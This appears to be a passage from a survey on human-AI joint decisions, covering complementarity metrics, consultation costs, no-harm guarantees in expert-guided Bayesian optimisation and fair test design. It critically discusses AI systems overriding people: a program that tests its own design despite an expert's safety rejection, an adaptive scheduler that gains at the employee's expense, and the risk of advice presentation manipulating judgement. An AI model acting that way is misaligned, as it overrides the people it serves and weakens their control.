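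Suppose a person is confident on half of the cases and right on 90% of those. On the other half, she is right 50% of the time and the AI 80%. If the AI contradicts her on 40% of her confident cases, r, the share of uncertain cases on which she follows the AI, is 0.6, and the pair gets 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the uncertain cases right. If it contradicts her on only 10%, r is 0.9 and the pair gets 77% right. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 83.5%, even though the AI is still right on 80% of the uncertain cases.

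A model trained to correct a person's weaknesses tends to contradict that person elsewhere, so Amin and colleagues trained two models. One learned to match people's answers where people are confident, and the other learned to be right where people are uncertain. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident in its own answer, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence. Under the paper's assumptions, the guaranteed minimum advantage over a single model is greatest when people are confident in half the cases and uncertain in the other half.

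The main test used photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five breeds of dog, which they often confuse. The human alone was right on 65.1% of the photographs.

| AI adviser | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model that matches the human | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model that covers the human's weaknesses | 61.0% | 70.0% |
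| Single model trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between the two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports relative gains in the pair's accuracy of up to 9% (6.0 percentage points) over the standard model and 6% (4.2 points) over the single model trained for the pair. With switching, the pair also scored ten points higher than the human alone, but 7.5 points lower than the switching system alone, which scored 82.6%. The result is therefore augmentation without complementarity, even though the researchers had stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for a human contribution.

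The researchers simulated these joint decisions from 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 images, using the same model of trust that they had designed the system for. In that model, the AI does no harm by agreeing with a person's confident mistake, because the person would have ignored a correction. A real person might have listened to the correction, or might have taken the AI's agreement as independent evidence that she was right.

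### Charging for the human's time

None of these scores counts what the person's involvement costs. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, subtract it:

utility = accuracy − c × (share of cases referred to a human)

If a wrong answer costs £100 and a consultation costs £10, c is 0.1. A consultation is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

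For each case, the system decides whether to consult a person, how to present the AI's prediction to them, and how to combine the two answers. It learns the likely result of each option from earlier data. When the penalty c changes, it recalculates the best option without further training. The table shows how often it consulted people, with c in the units of each task's score.

| Task | Cases referred when c = 0 | Cases referred when c = 0.1 |
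|---|---|---|
| Classifying art | 4% | 0% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 10% | 5% |
| Chest X-rays: airspace opacity | 94% | 0% |
| Chest X-rays: cardiomediastinal abnormality | 79% | 0% |
| Estimating house prices | 3% | 0% |

In some tasks, the AI alone was the best choice even when consulting people carried no penalty. On the art task, consulting a person every time gave 76.8% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for the AI alone. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, the diagnostic score was 0.768 with or without access to radiologists. For airspace opacity, however, access to radiologists raised the score from 0.697 to 0.795.

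The reported figures suggest that the system referred too few airspace opacity cases to radiologists when each referral reduced utility by c = 0.05. It referred 8% of cases and achieved a utility of 0.716. The policy it used at c = 0, which referred 94%, would have achieved 0.795 − 0.05 × 0.938 = 0.748. The test set had only 65 X-rays, so the difference could be due to chance.

A referral rate of zero doesn't always mean that people did no work. In the art and sarcasm tasks, the system already had the person's initial confidence and whether she agreed with the AI. In the house-price task, it could use her first estimate without incurring c, which applied only to revisions. The results for these three tasks also depend on simulated responses.

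The formula treats human involvement only as a drawback. That suits sarcasm detection, but a patient choosing between treatments may value having a say, so c could reasonably be negative in that case. Gao and colleagues also warn that a system that chooses how to present its advice could manipulate people's judgement.

### Guarantees against doing worse

Some methods come with a proof that the joint decision won't do much worse than one of the baselines. *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) gives such a proof for the agent-only baseline. *Bayesian optimisation* is a method for finding a good design when each test is slow or expensive. A battery researcher, for instance, may need a week to build and test one cell. A program uses the tests so far to estimate a range of plausible results for every untested design, then picks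 the next one to test.

In this method, an expert can accept or reject a proposed test, and the program learns to predict her answers. The program works in rounds and tries to make a score as low as possible.

1. The program picks one candidate from the test data alone, namely the design with the lowest plausible score.
2. It picks a second candidate by minimising (lowest plausible score) + λ × (predicted tendency of the expert to reject it). The weight λ rises when the expert seems likely to reject the program's choices.
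3. It considers the second candidate only if that design could still be the best one and if testing it would be informative enough. Otherwise it tests the first.
4. If the second candidate passes and the program is unsure what the expert would say, it asks her. If she rejects the design, the program looks for another.

Suppose lower scores are better and the program is almost certain that some design scores 6 or less. A second candidate whose score could plausibly fall between 4 and 9 passes the first check because it could be better, while one with a range of 7 to 9 fails. For the second check, the uncertainty about the expert's candidate must be at least 1/η of the uncertainty about the other candidate. The researchers set η, the initial trust in the expert, to 3.

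The *no-harm guarantee* puts an upper limit on *cumulative regret*, the total amount by which the tested designs fall short of the best one. With high probability, this limit grows no faster than it would without the expert, even if she gives deliberately bad advice. But the limit can be higher by a constant factor of (2 + η)/4, which is 1.25 when η is 3, so bad advice can still slow a particular search. A second guarantee is that the program asks the expert less and less often.

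Xu and colleagues tested the method on four battery problems with four experts, and compared it with the experts choosing designs without the program and the program running without the experts. On the two problems with familiar materials, the combination found good designs faster than either alone. On the other two, which had new materials, the experts alone did worse than random choice, and the combination performed about as well as the program alone. For the combined runs, the researchers used a model of the experts' answers, fitted to 50 judgements on each problem.

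They argue that it may be impossible to guarantee both faster progress with good advice and protection against bad advice. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) uses a preset schedule to reduce the expert's influence over time. This limits the long-run damage from bad advice but also weakens the effect of good advice. *LLINBO* (2025) extends the no-harm idea to advice from language models and describes it as a minimal, worst-case guarantee.

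If the human's and the agent's preferences conflict, a guarantee of this kind protects the agent's objective from the human. For example, an expert might reject a battery design because it contains a toxic solvent, which the score doesn't account for. The program would treat her rejections as unreliable advice about the score. She also can't veto a design, because whenever her candidate fails a check, the program tests its own without her approval.

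Other guarantees protect the human's contribution. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person lists the answers she considers plausible and the AI returns a revised list. If the correct answer is on her list, the AI must keep it with high probability. Removing it is called *counterfactual harm*. If she missed it, the AI should usually add it.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to conversations. The user sets a maximum rate for each kind of failure and decides what counts as having had the right answer, such as naming it once or insisting on it for two rounds. After each problem, the system learns the correct answer and adjusts how readily it includes options. The guarantee needs no assumptions about how people behave. In tests with a simulated medical task and with people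 solving picture puzzles, failures stayed near the chosen rates, and stricter or looser limits changed people's accuracy predictably.

The limit on how often the AI drops a correct answer the person named is a percentage of all problems, including those where she never had the correct answer. If she names it in 50 problems out of 100, a 5% limit lets the AI drop it in 5 of those 50, or 10% of the problems she had right. The guarantee covers only the AI's list, so she may still choose wrongly from it. Noorani and colleagues also rely on someone revealing the correct answer afterwards, which is rarely possible for a question of preference.

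### Testing a rule when preferences conflict

A fair test of an arbitration rule for conflicting preferences would include the following.

1. Both baselines, with equal information. If a person can state her goal in a sentence or a click, the agent-only baseline should have that goal too, unlike the solo Lunar Lander copilot. The human-only baseline needs the same data and time as the pair, without the agent's advice.
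2. Fixed-weight controls. A rule that adapts the human weight w should compete with several constant values of w, including one equal to its own average. If it can't beat them, the adaptation adds nothing.
3. Separate data for tuning. Researchers should choose the setting with one group of people and test it on another, which the wildfire study didn't do. If 40 settings are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 1 point, the best-looking one will seem about 2 points better than it is.
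4. Each party's utility, reported separately. The researchers should write down both scales before the test, and let the participants set their own priorities, as the building-search players did with a slider. They should also report how many users end up worse off than without the agent.
5. Felt control, measured beside performance. Researchers should collect these ratings before participants learn the outcome, unlike in the delivery-drone study. They should also ask whether participants would use the system again.
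6. Enough real people, and not only simulated ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, the average shortfall in the 2024 synthesis, a study needs about 300 people in each of two groups. It needs fewer if everyone tries both conditions. Most of the robot studies described earlier had fewer than 60 participants in total.

The invented results below show why the fourth and fifth items matter. An employee and a scheduling agent plan her working week. She wants uninterrupted mornings, and the agent's objective rewards filled meeting rooms. Each plan gets one score from 0 to 100 for her preferences and another for the agent's objective, and the combined score is their unweighted average.

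| Who decides | Employee's utility | Agent's objective | Combined score | Felt control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee alone | 72 | 50 | 61 | 6.1 |
| Agent alone | 48 | 84 | 66 | 2.0 |
| Both, with w fixed at 0.5 | 70 | 66 | 68 | 4.8 |
| Both, with an adaptive w | 60 | 88 | 74 | 3.9 |

The adaptive rule achieves complementarity on the combined score and beats the fixed weight by 6 points. But the whole gain comes from fuller meeting rooms, and the employee is 12 points worse off than when she plans her week alone. With the fixed weight, she loses 2 points and feels more in control.
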